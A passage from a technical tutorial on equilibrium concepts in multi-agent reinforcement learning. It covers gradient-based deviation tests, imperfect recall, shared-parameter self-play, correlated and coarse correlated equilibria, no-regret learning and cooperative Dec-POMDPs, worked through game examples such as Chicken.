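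Here $d(s)$ and $d'(s)$ measure how often play visits state $s$ before and after the deviation, and the first-order gain is the gain the gradient predicts for a policy change. In the left-right game at $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0$, the largest first-order gain is 0.03. The best deviation reaches the second choice 100 times as often, so the bound is $100 \times 0.03 = 3$, and the true gain is 1.01. A gradient close to zero is therefore weak evidence of a best response if the better policy would visit states that the current one rarely reaches.

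If every policy visits every state with positive probability, the ratio is finite, so by the bound the gain is zero whenever the gradient offers no improvement. The paper concludes that the stationary points, where no agent's own gradient offers an improvement, are exactly the Nash equilibria. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) proves the same equivalence for a wider class of games that contains Markov games, and notes that in general every equilibrium is stationary but a stationary point need not be an equilibrium. Even where the equivalence holds, gradient training may not converge, and it can cycle even in one-shot games.

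Trained agents show a similar gap between short and long searches. POLA trains an agent while anticipating a few of its opponent's learning steps, and the agent learns reciprocal cooperation in the Coin Game, a grid-world social dilemma. Aghajohari and colleagues played POLA agents against Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates a best response by looking ahead through many possible continuations. The search exploited them, earning more than it would have from full cooperation. Against the agents trained with the detective, the best response it found was to cooperate fully.

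### When a one-step test is enough

With perfect recall, one-step tests do suffice, provided that the researcher runs them in the right places and measures the gain in the right way. This is the *one-shot deviation principle*, which Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, restate for games with hidden information. It has three conditions:

- The player has perfect recall.
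- No one-step change raises its expected return at any information set, including those that play never reaches, when the return is measured from that information set onward.
- The beliefs used in those measurements are *consistent*. Where play reaches an information set, they follow from Bayes' rule. Elsewhere they are the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for strategies that try every action with a small probability.

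Under these conditions, no larger change helps either. In the left-right game, the second condition fails at the second choice, where taking 2 instead of 0 gains 2, even though the same change gains nothing when measured from the start.

The proof undoes a deviation one decision at a time. Suppose that a policy $\pi'$ does better than $\pi$ in a game with finitely many steps. From each of the latest histories at which the two differ, $\pi'$ differs from $\pi$ by a single choice. By assumption that choice gains nothing, so the player can switch it back without lowering the return. Repeating this for the next latest differences turns $\pi'$ into $\pi$ after finitely many steps without ever lowering the return, so $\pi'$ could not have been better.

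If a player's beliefs at different decisions contradict each other, checking one-step changes can miss a better plan. Suppose a coin lies hidden under a cup. The player can stop and take 1, or continue and bet on the face, winning 2 if it is right and nothing otherwise. It learns nothing about the coin between the two decisions, but it is sure of heads at the first and sure of tails at the second. Its plan is to stop, and to bet on tails if it ever gets to bet. At the second decision, switching to heads seems to lower its return from 2 to 0. At the first, continuing seems to lower its return from 1 to 0, because it would then bet on tails. Neither one-step change looks good, yet by its first belief, continuing and betting on heads would earn 2. Graf and colleagues give a game tree with the same defect. They add that the principle holds under weaker conditions than full consistency, one by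 Ebbe Hendon and colleagues and a still weaker one by Andrés Perea.

Beliefs are not a serious obstacle for a Nash test. Because the other policies are fixed, the best-response POMDP defines a belief at every history the deviator could reach through its own actions. The deviator's action probabilities cancel from this belief because the history records its actions. Histories that the deviator cannot reach under any policy don't affect its return, so it is enough to check for one-step gains at every history the deviator can reach under some policy. If the current joint policy gives all of these histories positive probability, a zero first-order gain at each one implies a best response, as it does for states in a Markov game.

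Passing the one-step test everywhere is sufficient for a best response but not necessary. The two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but if one of them defects by accident, the other would earn −10 from then on by forgiving it and −23.7 by retaliating as tit-for-tat prescribes. This one-step gain does not violate the Nash condition, because play never reaches that history, but it does violate stricter equilibrium concepts.

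### Forgetful agents and their multiple selves

The proof fails if the agent forgets what it did earlier. Switching one choice back is harmless only if the agent remembers everything about its earlier actions that affects the value of that choice at that information set. In the forgetful penalty shoot-out, the value of kicking left depends on the earlier pick, which the shooter has forgotten.

With all probabilities at 1/2, the shooter earns 1/4. As the previous section noted, it gains nothing by changing either pick alone, but it gains 1/4 by always picking the same side. Exploration doesn't help, because the shooter already reaches both decisions in every episode. If the shooter raises both probabilities by δ, its return becomes $1/4 + \delta^2$, so raising each by 0.1 adds only 0.01, and the gradient at $\delta = 0$ is zero.

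Game theorists have a name for profiles that pass this weaker test. The *multiselves* approach treats a forgetful player as a team of separate selves who share a payoff, each of whom controls only the decision in front of it. Two versions of the idea differ only when a player is absentminded:

- In a *causal* multiselves equilibrium, no self gains by changing its action at one visit, on the assumption that the player keeps to its policy at every other visit.
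- In an *evidential* one, no self gains by a change that applies at every visit to the same information set.

The names come from causal and evidential decision theory, two theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, a player evaluates the present choice only by what it causes. In evidential decision theory, the player also considers what the choice indicates about their behaviour at moments they cannot distinguish from the present one.

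The causal version is exactly what a zero gradient gives. Tewolde and colleagues restate the key fact, which goes back to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. For an information set $I$ and an action $a$,

$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial \pi_i(a \mid I)} = \sum_{h \in I} \Pr(h \mid \pi)\; U_i(\pi \mid h, a).$$

The right side sums, over the positions in $I$, the probability of reaching each position times the expected return from taking $a$ there once and then following the policy. The equation follows from the product rule because the return is a polynomial in the action probabilities. The probability of a path that visits $I$ three times contains three factors from $I$, so differentiating gives one term per visit, in which the player takes $a$ at that visit and follows its policy at the other two.

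The theorem is that a profile is a causal multiselves equilibrium if and only if each player's policy is a stationary point (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point) of that player's own return, with the other players' policies fixed. This means that no small change within the allowed probabilities gives a first-order improvement. A given profile is easy to check because the first-order gain is linear in the new action probabilities, so testing pure actions is enough.

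Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, even if it has no Nash equilibrium. They regard it as the natural concept for a player that can predict its future choices but cannot control them. In their example, a driver flees a policeman along a motorway with two exits that look the same to her. The policeman waits either at the first exit or on the road beyond the second, and a camera always catches her if she takes the second exit. She earns 1 from him if she escapes.

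Suppose the driver always exits and the policeman waits at the first exit. She earns 0. If she drives on once and then exits as planned, the camera catches her and she still earns 0. The policeman can't improve on catching her every time, so the profile is a causal multiselves equilibrium. But she would escape for certain if she changed her policy to always driving on. That is an evidential deviation, since it changes her action at both visits. She has only one information set, so her evidential deviations are the same as her whole-policy deviations. Since this game has no Nash equilibrium, it therefore has no evidential equilibrium either.

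The gain that each test finds, measured in expected return from the start, depends on how much the deviator may change:

| What the deviator may change | Plan "left, and 0 if asked" | Shoot-out, all probabilities 1/2 | Driver who always exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy (Nash) | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| One information set, at every visit (evidential) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One visit (causal, or gradient) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

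Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential multiselves equilibrium, and every evidential multiselves equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse holds. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) adds that the evidential and causal versions coincide when no player is absentminded.

A policy that passes the causal test can fall arbitrarily far short of a Nash equilibrium in payoff. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Two rights earn 2, two lefts earn 1, and a mismatch earns nothing. "Left twice" passes the causal test because changing either choice alone leads to a mismatch, and it would still pass if two rights earned a million. With the original payoffs, keeping 5% exploration at each choice does not help, since right then has an expected payoff of 0.1, against 0.95 for left. In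 the shoot-out, by contrast, a small random shift in the correct direction raises the payoff immediately.

Algorithms for forgetful agents mostly aim at the causal concept, because finding the best policy is NP-hard. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these algorithms on 61 single-player problems. A commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum finished only on tiny instances. Regret matching, a family of methods from poker research, found stationary points faster than projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude, and reached values at least as high. A researcher can use such a method to look for a forgetful deviator's best response, but failing to find an improvement supports only the weaker claim.

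Even that claim needs care for large networks. The theorem concerns the action probabilities, and a network may be unable to change the probabilities at one information set without changing them at others. The weights can then be stationary even if the probabilities are not.

### One network in several seats

Many researchers train one network that plays for all the agents. A change in its weights changes every player's policy at once, so it isn't a unilateral deviation. The equilibrium claim therefore depends on how the training code computes the gradient.

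In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let the network cooperate with probability $p$ in both seats. Each player's expected payoff is

$$-p^2 - 5p(1-p) - 3(1-p)^2 = p^2 + p - 3.$$

The training objective increases with $p$ up to $p = 1$, so a network optimised through both seats learns to cooperate and earns −1 in each. A player can still gain 1 by defecting alone, so the policy that maximises this objective is not a Nash equilibrium.

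Now treat the opponent as a frozen copy that cooperates with probability $q$. The player's payoff is $pq - 2p + 3q - 3$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $q - 2$, which is always negative. The network learns to defect a little more, the researcher updates the copy to match, and the process ends at mutual defection, which is the equilibrium. The two training signals at $q = p$ are related by

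$$\underbrace{2p + 1}_{\text{both seats}} = \underbrace{(p - 2)}_{\text{own seat}} + \underbrace{(p + 3)}_{\text{other seat}}.$$

The second term measures how much a player benefits when its opponent cooperates more. A unilateral deviation can't produce that benefit. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, differentiating one player's return through both seats is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards. They deliberately add this self-play term to training to encourage an agent to cooperate with copies of itself.

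In a policy-gradient implementation, the choice of which return multiplies each player's log-probability gradient can determine whether the update is a unilateral deviation. If the code multiplies both players' gradients by the first player's return, it changes both policies to increase that return. If it multiplies each player's gradient by that player's own return, it computes the same update as training against a frozen copy, even though no separate copy exists in memory. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Vadori, Ganesh et al., 2020) proves that standard parameter sharing does the latter, with an expected gradient equal to that of a randomly chosen agent's return when only that agent's policy changes.

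In a zero-sum game, optimising one network through both seats gives a zero gradient for every policy, because whatever one seat wins the other loses. A rock-paper-scissors network that always plays rock earns 0 against itself and looks stationary, though an opponent who plays paper beats it every time. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a stronger result for GRPO, a training method for language models that scores each sampled answer relative to the others in its group. If each answer proposes a strategy for both roles and is scored in both within a single group, the strategic part of the gradient cancels exactly in every batch, not just on average. Using separate copies of the policy avoids the problem.

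Vadori and colleagues call a policy a *shared equilibrium* if no other policy earns more, averaged over the seats, when one agent switches to it and all the others keep the current one. For interchangeable agents, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. They prove that self-play with improvements of at least ε per update gets within ε of a shared equilibrium in finitely many updates if the game has a bounded measure of "skill" that rises by some minimum amount with every such improvement. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the probability of defecting is such a measure. An improvement of 0.1 requires raising that probability by more than 0.05, so fewer than 20 such improvements are possible. Rock-paper-scissors has no such measure among pure strategies, because improvements can cycle.

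When the seats differ, the average gain across seats can hide a profitable deviation. Suppose the policy does not know which of two seats it occupies, and switching to another action gains 1 in the first seat and loses 2 in the second. The switch loses 0.5 on average, so it does not rule out a shared equilibrium, but the agent in the first seat would still gain 1 by switching alone. Even if the policy can tell the seats apart, an average gain of at most 0.1 over ten agents still allows one agent to gain 1. To support a Nash claim for the original game, the researcher has to train a separate deviator for each seat that differs, with the shared network frozen in all the other seats.

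## Joint policies whose agents act in correlation

Every deviation test so far has frozen the other agents' policies and varied one, which works if each agent randomises on its own. But a central controller may choose everybody's actions at once, or several networks may read the same random seed. A researcher may also describe a training run by the joint actions that the agents took over thousands of episodes. In all these cases the joint policy is a single distribution σ over joint actions, and it may not split into one policy per agent. (An agent that privately draws one of its own policies per episode creates no such correlation.)

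When actions are correlated, an agent's own action is evidence about what the others will do. Whether deviating increases its expected return therefore depends on what it knows when it decides to deviate.

### Deviating before or after the recommendation

Suppose that a mediator draws a joint action $a$ from σ and privately tells each agent its own part, $a_i$. The agents may obey or not. The distribution σ is a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no agent gains by changing its action after it hears the recommendation:

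$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\,[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\,[u_i(a)] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every rule } \phi: A_i \to A_i.$$

A rule φ assigns an action to each recommendation, for example "swerve when told to go straight, and otherwise obey". Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial's 1978 *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires the inequality only for constant rules. The agent must choose, before hearing its recommendation, between obeying it and playing one fixed action. Constant rules are a subset of all rules, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

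If σ is a product of independent policies, the recommendation contains no information about the other agents, and both conditions reduce to the Nash condition. A correlated equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a product distribution. Allowing agents to gain up to ε by deviating gives approximate versions of both concepts.

Both conditions are linear in the probabilities σ(a), so a linear program can find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. However, the program has $k^n$ variables for $n$ agents with $k$ actions each, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to act independently, which is not a linear condition, so the same method does not find Nash equilibria of general games.

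### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers are on a collision course, and each can stay on course or leave the road.

| | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Leave | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and the other leaves. In the third, each driver stays with probability 1/3 and earns an expected 14/3, or about 4.67.

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. If both obey, each earns (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5 on average. A driver who hears "stay" knows that the other will leave, so obeying earns 7 and leaving earns 6. A driver who hears "leave" knows only that the other is equally likely to stay or leave, so on average obeying earns 4 and staying earns 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

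The mediator can do slightly better with Garrido-Merchán's distribution, which gives "both leave" probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes 1/4. Each driver's expected payoff is then 5.25, and no correlated equilibrium of the game has a higher total payoff. A driver told to leave believes with probability 2/3 that the other will leave too, so leaving and staying both have an expected payoff of 14/3. If "both leave" were any more likely, that driver would stay.

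The deviation gain depends on whether the recommendations are secret. Suppose the three outcomes are equally likely and both drivers see the whole draw. When the draw is "both leave", each driver knows that the other will leave and can gain 1 by staying. This happens a third of the time, so the deviation gain is 1/3, although the joint actions and payoffs are unchanged.

A public draw can still make the drivers' joint policy stable. If a coin that both can see selects one of the two pure equilibria, each driver earns 4.5 on average, and neither can gain by deviating after either result. Both drivers must see the same coin. Each stays half the time under this joint policy, but if they did so independently, each would earn only (0 + 7 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.75 on average, and either could raise that to 4 by always leaving.

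| How the drivers choose | Payoff each | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each staying with probability 1/3 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Three outcomes equally likely, private recommendations | 5 | 0 |
| Three outcomes equally likely, public draw | 5 | 1/3 |
| Public coin over the two pure equilibria | 4.5 | 0 |
| Independently, each staying with probability 1/2 | 3.75 | 1/4 |

Splitting a correlated policy into independent policies, one per agent, sometimes still gives a Nash equilibrium. With three equally likely outcomes, each driver stays a third of the time, which happens to be the mixed Nash equilibrium. With Garrido-Merchán's weights, each driver stays a quarter of the time, and either driver can gain about 0.19 by deviating from the independent policies.

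### What a public seed can support

The public coin in Chicken illustrates a general rule for one-shot games. Suppose all agents see a random signal $s$ and then play a product policy $\pi^s$, adding only private randomness. A deviating agent also sees $s$, so it can treat each value of the signal as a separate game. No agent can profit by deviating if and only if $\pi^s$ is a Nash equilibrium for every $s$ that occurs. A seed visible to all agents therefore supports exactly the mixtures of Nash equilibria.

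In Chicken, the three Nash equilibria give the two drivers total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, so no mixture of them gives 10, the total under the private recommendations. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, discuss Aumann's original example, which keeps these payoffs and adds a third action for each player. The best Nash equilibrium there gives each player 4.67, while private signals about a shared random draw give each player 5. They note that no mixture of Nash payoffs gives this result.

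Garrido-Merchán describes the mediator as a shared random seed that every policy can read. A lookup table turns the seed into a joint action, and each network receives only its own action. A deviator that can read the seed and knows the table knows everyone's action. With his weights on the joint actions in Chicken, half the time it would gain 1 by deviating. The correlated equilibrium claim holds only if the deviator in the test receives its own action and not the seed.

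The agents' knowledge is what counts, and a public channel can still give each agent private knowledge. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* shows that one public announcement can replace private recommendations if the players first send the mediator private messages. In a simple version, each driver privately sends the mediator a random bit as a secret key. The mediator then announces both recommendations, flipping each one whose driver sent a 1. Both drivers hear the whole announcement, but each can decode only its own recommendation.

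Two agents can produce a public coin without a mediator by simultaneously announcing random bits and checking whether they match. The result is fair as long as one agent picks its bit uniformly at random. But talking openly gives both agents the same information, so it cannot take them beyond mixtures of Nash equilibria. Private signals that the players design themselves don't help much either. Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2026) let each player privately design a source of signals and then choose one of the sources at random. In almost all two-player games, the resulting payoffs are particular mixtures of two Nash payoffs.

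### What the coarse condition lets through

Garrido-Merchán shows that in a game with two actions per player, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Chicken cannot distinguish the two concepts, but rock-paper-scissors can. Suppose both players are always told to play the same action, each of the three with probability 1/3. Every game is a tie, and both players get 0. A player who commits in advance to any one action faces each opposing action a third of the time and also averages 0, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will play rock and can win by switching to paper. A player who changes only this recommendation gains 1/3 per game on average, and one who always plays the action that beats the recommendation gains 1.

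Coarse correlated equilibria can pay more than any correlated equilibrium, provided that the players can bind themselves. Forges and Ray go through an example by Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is (Top, Left), which gives each player a payoff of 3. If a mediator instead picks each of the three diagonal cells with equal probability, each player's expected payoff is 4. A player who refuses to take part while the other accepts gets at most 8/3 in expectation. Accepting is therefore better, as long as players must decide before they see the recommendation and cannot change their decision afterwards.

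Yet the row player has to play Bottom a third of the time, even though Bottom pays less than Top whatever the column player does. A joint policy can therefore pass the coarse test while one agent regularly takes a strictly dominated action. For software agents, the coarse test is the right one only if something outside the agent, such as the controller's code, carries out the action once the agent has committed to the joint policy.

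### Several steps, and four concepts

In a game with several steps, the mediator draws a deterministic plan for each player. It can reveal a player's whole plan at the start or one move at a time, and the player can decide whether to obey before or after it sees the recommendation. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, arrange the resulting concepts in a grid:

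| What the mediator reveals | Player decides before seeing it | Player decides after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan at the start | normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) | normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) |
| One move at a time | extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE) | extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) |

The NFCE is Aumann's correlated equilibrium applied to the payoff table of plans. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the EFCE for games with perfect recall. A device draws a move for every information set before play begins, but a player learns each move only on reaching its information set. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations. In an EFCCE, which Farina and colleagues added, the player decides at each information set whether to accept the recommended move before seeing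 it, and refusing also ends the recommendations.

To see how much the timing matters, suppose we add a first step to Chicken. Driver 1 can stop the game and take 4, leaving driver 2 with 0, or play on. If driver 1 plays on, a fair coin selects one of the two pure equilibria of Chicken, and the mediator tells each driver what to do. Driver 1 should always play on, because doing so earns 4.5 on average.

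If the mediator reveals the whole plan at the start, driver 1 reads "play on, then leave" half the time. Following that plan is worth 2 and stopping is worth 4, so the expected deviation gain is half of 2, or 1, and the joint policy is not an NFCE. If driver 1 instead learns its second move only after playing on, it plays on, because that is worth 4.5 on average and stopping is worth 4. Neither driver gains by disobeying once in Chicken, so the same joint policy is an EFCE.

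The opposite can't happen. A deviator that knows its whole plan can imitate one that learns its plan move by move, simply by ignoring what it isn't yet supposed to know. If the better-informed deviator gains nothing, neither does the other. Every NFCE is therefore an EFCE. Farina and colleagues prove the inclusions for the two coarse concepts, which completes the chain:

$$\text{Nash} \;\subseteq\; \text{NFCE} \;\subseteq\; \text{EFCE} \;\subseteq\; \text{EFCCE} \;\subseteq\; \text{NFCCE}.$$

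Every normal-form correlated equilibrium (NFCE) is also an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE). Garrido-Merchán instead places the EFCE set between the Nash equilibria and the NFCEs, which the two-step Chicken game shows to be wrong. Von Stengel and Forges present the EFCE as an extension of Aumann's concept, and Farina and colleagues note that the best EFCE has a total payoff at least as high as any NFCE. The EFCE set is larger because its mediator reveals less to the players, which gives them fewer reasons to disobey each recommendation.

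Farina and colleagues also computed the payoffs possible under EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE in small games. In a bargaining game called Sheriff, the set of possible payoffs grew from EFCE to EFCCE and again from EFCCE to NFCCE. In a three-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, it grew only from EFCE to EFCCE, and in a Battleship game, only from EFCCE to NFCCE.

### Matching an implementation to a concept

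A system's code usually determines what a deviating agent could know, and therefore which condition a researcher should test.

| How the system correlates actions | What a deviator knows | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| All agents can read one seed at reset | everybody's plan, apart from private randomness | mixture of Nash equilibria |
| Each agent privately receives its own plan at reset | its own plan | NFCE |
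| Each agent privately receives its next move at each step, until it disobeys | its own moves so far | EFCE |
| Each agent signs up for the episode before any signal, and the controller then acts for it | only the distribution | NFCCE |

A real system may not match any row of the table exactly. If an agent keeps receiving signals after disobeying one, it has more information than a deviator in an EFCE, so fewer joint policies satisfy the equilibrium condition. Forges and Ray discuss a related concept, the *autonomous correlated equilibrium*, whose signals arrive gradually from a source that does not depend on the game.

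Public signals that arrive during the episode also have different effects from a public seed at reset. In the two-step Chicken game, the coin can safely be public as long as the drivers see it only after driver 1 has played on. The resulting joint policy is not a mixture of Nash equilibria of the two-step game, because driver 1 would not enter if it knew it would have to leave. Prokopovych and Smith (2003) find that, in infinitely repeated games with discounting, combining public and private signals can give equilibrium payoffs that public signals alone cannot.

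A controller that pools the agents' observations can produce joint policies that none of the four concepts covers. In the rescuer example with the payoff table, a controller that sees both signals can send both rescuers to the victim's door with probability 0.8, for an expected return of 6. No distribution over pairs of plans can return more than 2.8, the largest cell in the table, because its return is an average of the cells. The controller does better because it passes on information about the world as well as a coordinated random draw. The matching concept is Roger Myerson's *communication equilibrium*, in which agents report to a mediator and receive recommendations. A deviation test must therefore let an agent misreport its observations as well as disobey its recommendations. Albrecht and colleagues describe central learning, which trains one policy over joint actions and tells each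 agent its part. If the agents cannot refuse, this is a single-agent problem and no equilibrium condition applies.

### What no-regret self-play reaches

Training can correlate the agents' actions even if the agents share no random seed. Because they adapt to each other, what one does in a given episode of training is correlated with what the other does in that episode. Results about *no-regret* learning describe this correlation.

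An agent's *external regret* after $T$ episodes is the extra reward that it would have collected by playing the best single action every time, if the other agents' actions had been the same:

$$\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t)\right].$$

Let $\bar\sigma$ be the distribution that gives each joint action the frequency with which it occurred. Dividing by $T$ turns the sum into an average over $\bar\sigma$:

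$$\frac{1}{T}\,\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \bar\sigma}[u_i(a)].$$

The right side is the gain from the best constant deviation. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, $\bar\sigma$ is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium, whatever algorithm produced the play. *Internal regret* compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by replacing one particular action with another every time it played that action. If every agent's internal regret also vanishes, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's (2000) version of regret matching achieves this.

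For games with several steps, Albrecht and colleagues define regret over policies, holding fixed the policies that the other agents used in each episode. The agent's alternative is one policy for the whole episode, chosen without any signal, so vanishing regret leads to the NFCCE, the largest set in the chain.

The result concerns the whole training run. To play the equilibrium, the agents would have to jointly pick one past episode at random and use the policies they had then, without looking up which episode it was and deviating. Two final networks that act independently are a different joint policy, so the result does not cover them.

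### Why the averages work in zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, the agents do not need the shared draw. Let $U$ be player 1's return, $\bar u$ its average over the run, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the two players' average strategies. In a game with several steps, these average strategies are mixtures over whole policies or the equivalent merged policies. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε.

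1. Player 1's regret gives $U(x, \bar y) \le \bar u + \varepsilon$ for every strategy $x$, because $U$ is linear in the opponent's mixture.
2. Player 2 wants to lower the same number, so its regret gives $U(\bar x, y) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon$ for every $y$. In particular, $U(\bar x, \bar y) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon$.
3. Subtracting, player 1 can gain at most $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from $(\bar x, \bar y)$. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers player 2.

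The average strategies, played independently, are therefore a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. ∎

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) remark in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. This is true of the payoffs and of each player's average strategy, but not always of the joint play. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players who always tie, using each action a third of the time, each play their Nash equilibrium strategy on average and get the equilibrium payoff of 0, but their joint play is not even a correlated equilibrium.

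This also limits what a researcher can learn from logged actions. Gauthier and colleagues monitor play by betting against equilibrium. Each pair of a player and a fixed alternative action has an imaginary gambler, whose wealth grows whenever the alternative would have earned a higher payoff than the actual action. An alarm sounds if any gambler's wealth passes a threshold, which is 120 times the initial stake for two players with three actions each and a 5% rate of false alarms. Their test for Nash equilibrium assumes that the players act independently. In a long series of ties at rock-paper-scissors, the gamblers would have no advantage, because each fixed action does as well on average as the actual play. Detecting the problem takes a gambler that bets on rules such as "play paper whenever the player chose rock".

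### Why they fail in general

Suppose two learners in Chicken alternate between the pure equilibria, with driver 1 staying in odd episodes and driver 2 in even ones. Each earns 4.5 on average. Always leaving would have earned 4 and always staying 3.5, so each driver's average regret is −0.5, which is better than no-regret learning requires. But each driver's average strategy is to stay half the time, and if the drivers play these strategies independently, each earns 3.75 and could gain 0.25 by always leaving.

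Step 1 of the proof still holds here, since always leaving earns less than the drivers' average of 4.5. But separating the strategies lowers the drivers' own return from 4.5 to 3.75. The opponent's regret bound would prevent this drop in a zero-sum game, where it concerns the same payoff, but in Chicken it concerns a different one. With three or more agents, step 1 can also fail, even in zero-sum games, because the other agents' actions may be correlated with each other and their separate averages lose that correlation.

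Better algorithms don't fully remove the difficulty. Garrido-Merchán notes that no *uncoupled* learning rule, in which each agent adjusts without using the others' payoffs, reaches Nash equilibria in general. He also counts every bandit and policy-gradient method among the rules that reach coarse correlated equilibria, which is too broad. Projected gradient ascent with a shrinking step size has vanishing regret in one-shot games, but a deep network trained on sampled episodes has no such guarantee. The claim that self-play converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium therefore needs measured regret to support it.

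### Guarantees under partial observability

Counterfactual regret minimisation has the strongest classical guarantee for games with hidden information. It adjusts an agent's strategy separately at each information set, and together these adjustments drive the agent's average regret over whole episodes to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt T)$ after $T$ iterations, so halving the bound on the gain from deviating takes four times as many iterations. With more players, or in games that are not zero-sum, each agent's average regret still goes to zero, but this guarantees only that the average joint play approaches the set of normal-form coarse correlated equilibria (NFCCEs).

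Counterfactual regret minimisation in its basic form traverses a known game tree. For agents that must learn the environment from experience, Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that a polynomial number of episodes is enough to find approximate Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of a partially observable Markov game. This holds when there are few agents and the game is weakly revealing, meaning that observations are informative enough about the hidden state. The polynomial bound applies to episodes, not computing time.

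Finding a good equilibrium is harder than finding some equilibrium. In two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves, Farina and colleagues use linear programming to compute the EFCCE or NFCCE with the highest total payoff in polynomial time. With chance moves or a third player, the problem becomes NP-hard. Almost every partially observable environment has chance moves, because it draws the initial state, transitions and observations at random.

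## Shared rewards and several equilibria

In cooperative reinforcement learning, every agent receives the same reward. Researchers call such a POSG a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). The usual goal is an *optimal* joint policy, which has the highest possible return. The Nash condition requires only that no agent can raise the return by changing its own policy. Every optimal joint policy therefore meets the Nash condition, but some equilibria are far from optimal. Agents can also fail when they play together if each comes from a different optimal joint policy.

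### Optimal joint policies are stable

Let $U$ be the shared return, let agent $i$ choose from a policy class $\Pi_i$, and let $\pi^*$ maximise $U$ over all combinations in $\Pi_1 \times \cdots \times \Pi_n$. If agent $i$ switches to some $\pi_i'$ in its class, the new joint policy is still one of these combinations, so

$$U(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^*) \le U(\pi^*).$$

This is the Nash condition. ∎

By the same argument, a joint policy whose return is within ε of the maximum is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The proof does not assume perfect recall, so an optimal combination of feedforward policies is an equilibrium among feedforward policies. A player who switches to a policy with memory may still gain.

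The proof requires identical rewards, so a shaping bonus that only one agent receives can invalidate it. It also requires the maximisation to cover every unilateral deviation, which a search over policies shared by all agents does not do.

Economists studied shared payoffs under the name of team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s. A set of decision rules is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can raise the team's payoff by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. This is the Nash condition for a shared reward. Radner proved in 1962 that person-by-person optimal rules are optimal for the team if each member acts once, nobody influences what the others observe, the payoff is smooth and concave in the members' actions, and some technical conditions hold. The two rescuers each act once, but their payoff isn't concave. If the reward for splitting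 up is −10, they get 0 when both always go left or both always go right, but an average of −5 under the policy halfway between, in which each tosses a coin.

### The rescuers' equilibria

With a penalty of 10 for splitting up, the rescuers' payoff table has three equilibria in deterministic plans. In FF, both rescuers follow their signals, and the return is 2.8. In LL and RR, both always enter the same fixed door, and the return is 0. If one rescuer at LL starts following its signal, the return falls to −2, and if one switches to the right door, it falls to −10, so both would have to change at once to reach 2.8.

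How many equilibria there are depends on the reward for splitting up, $p$, which was −10 in the table. The returns that matter are:

- FF returns $6 + 0.32p$, because the rescuers split up 32% of the time.
- LL and RR return 0 for any $p$, because the rescuers never split up.
- One rescuer following its signal while the other always goes left returns $3 + 0.5p$.
- II, in which both go to the door that their signal speaks against, returns $-6 + 0.32p$.

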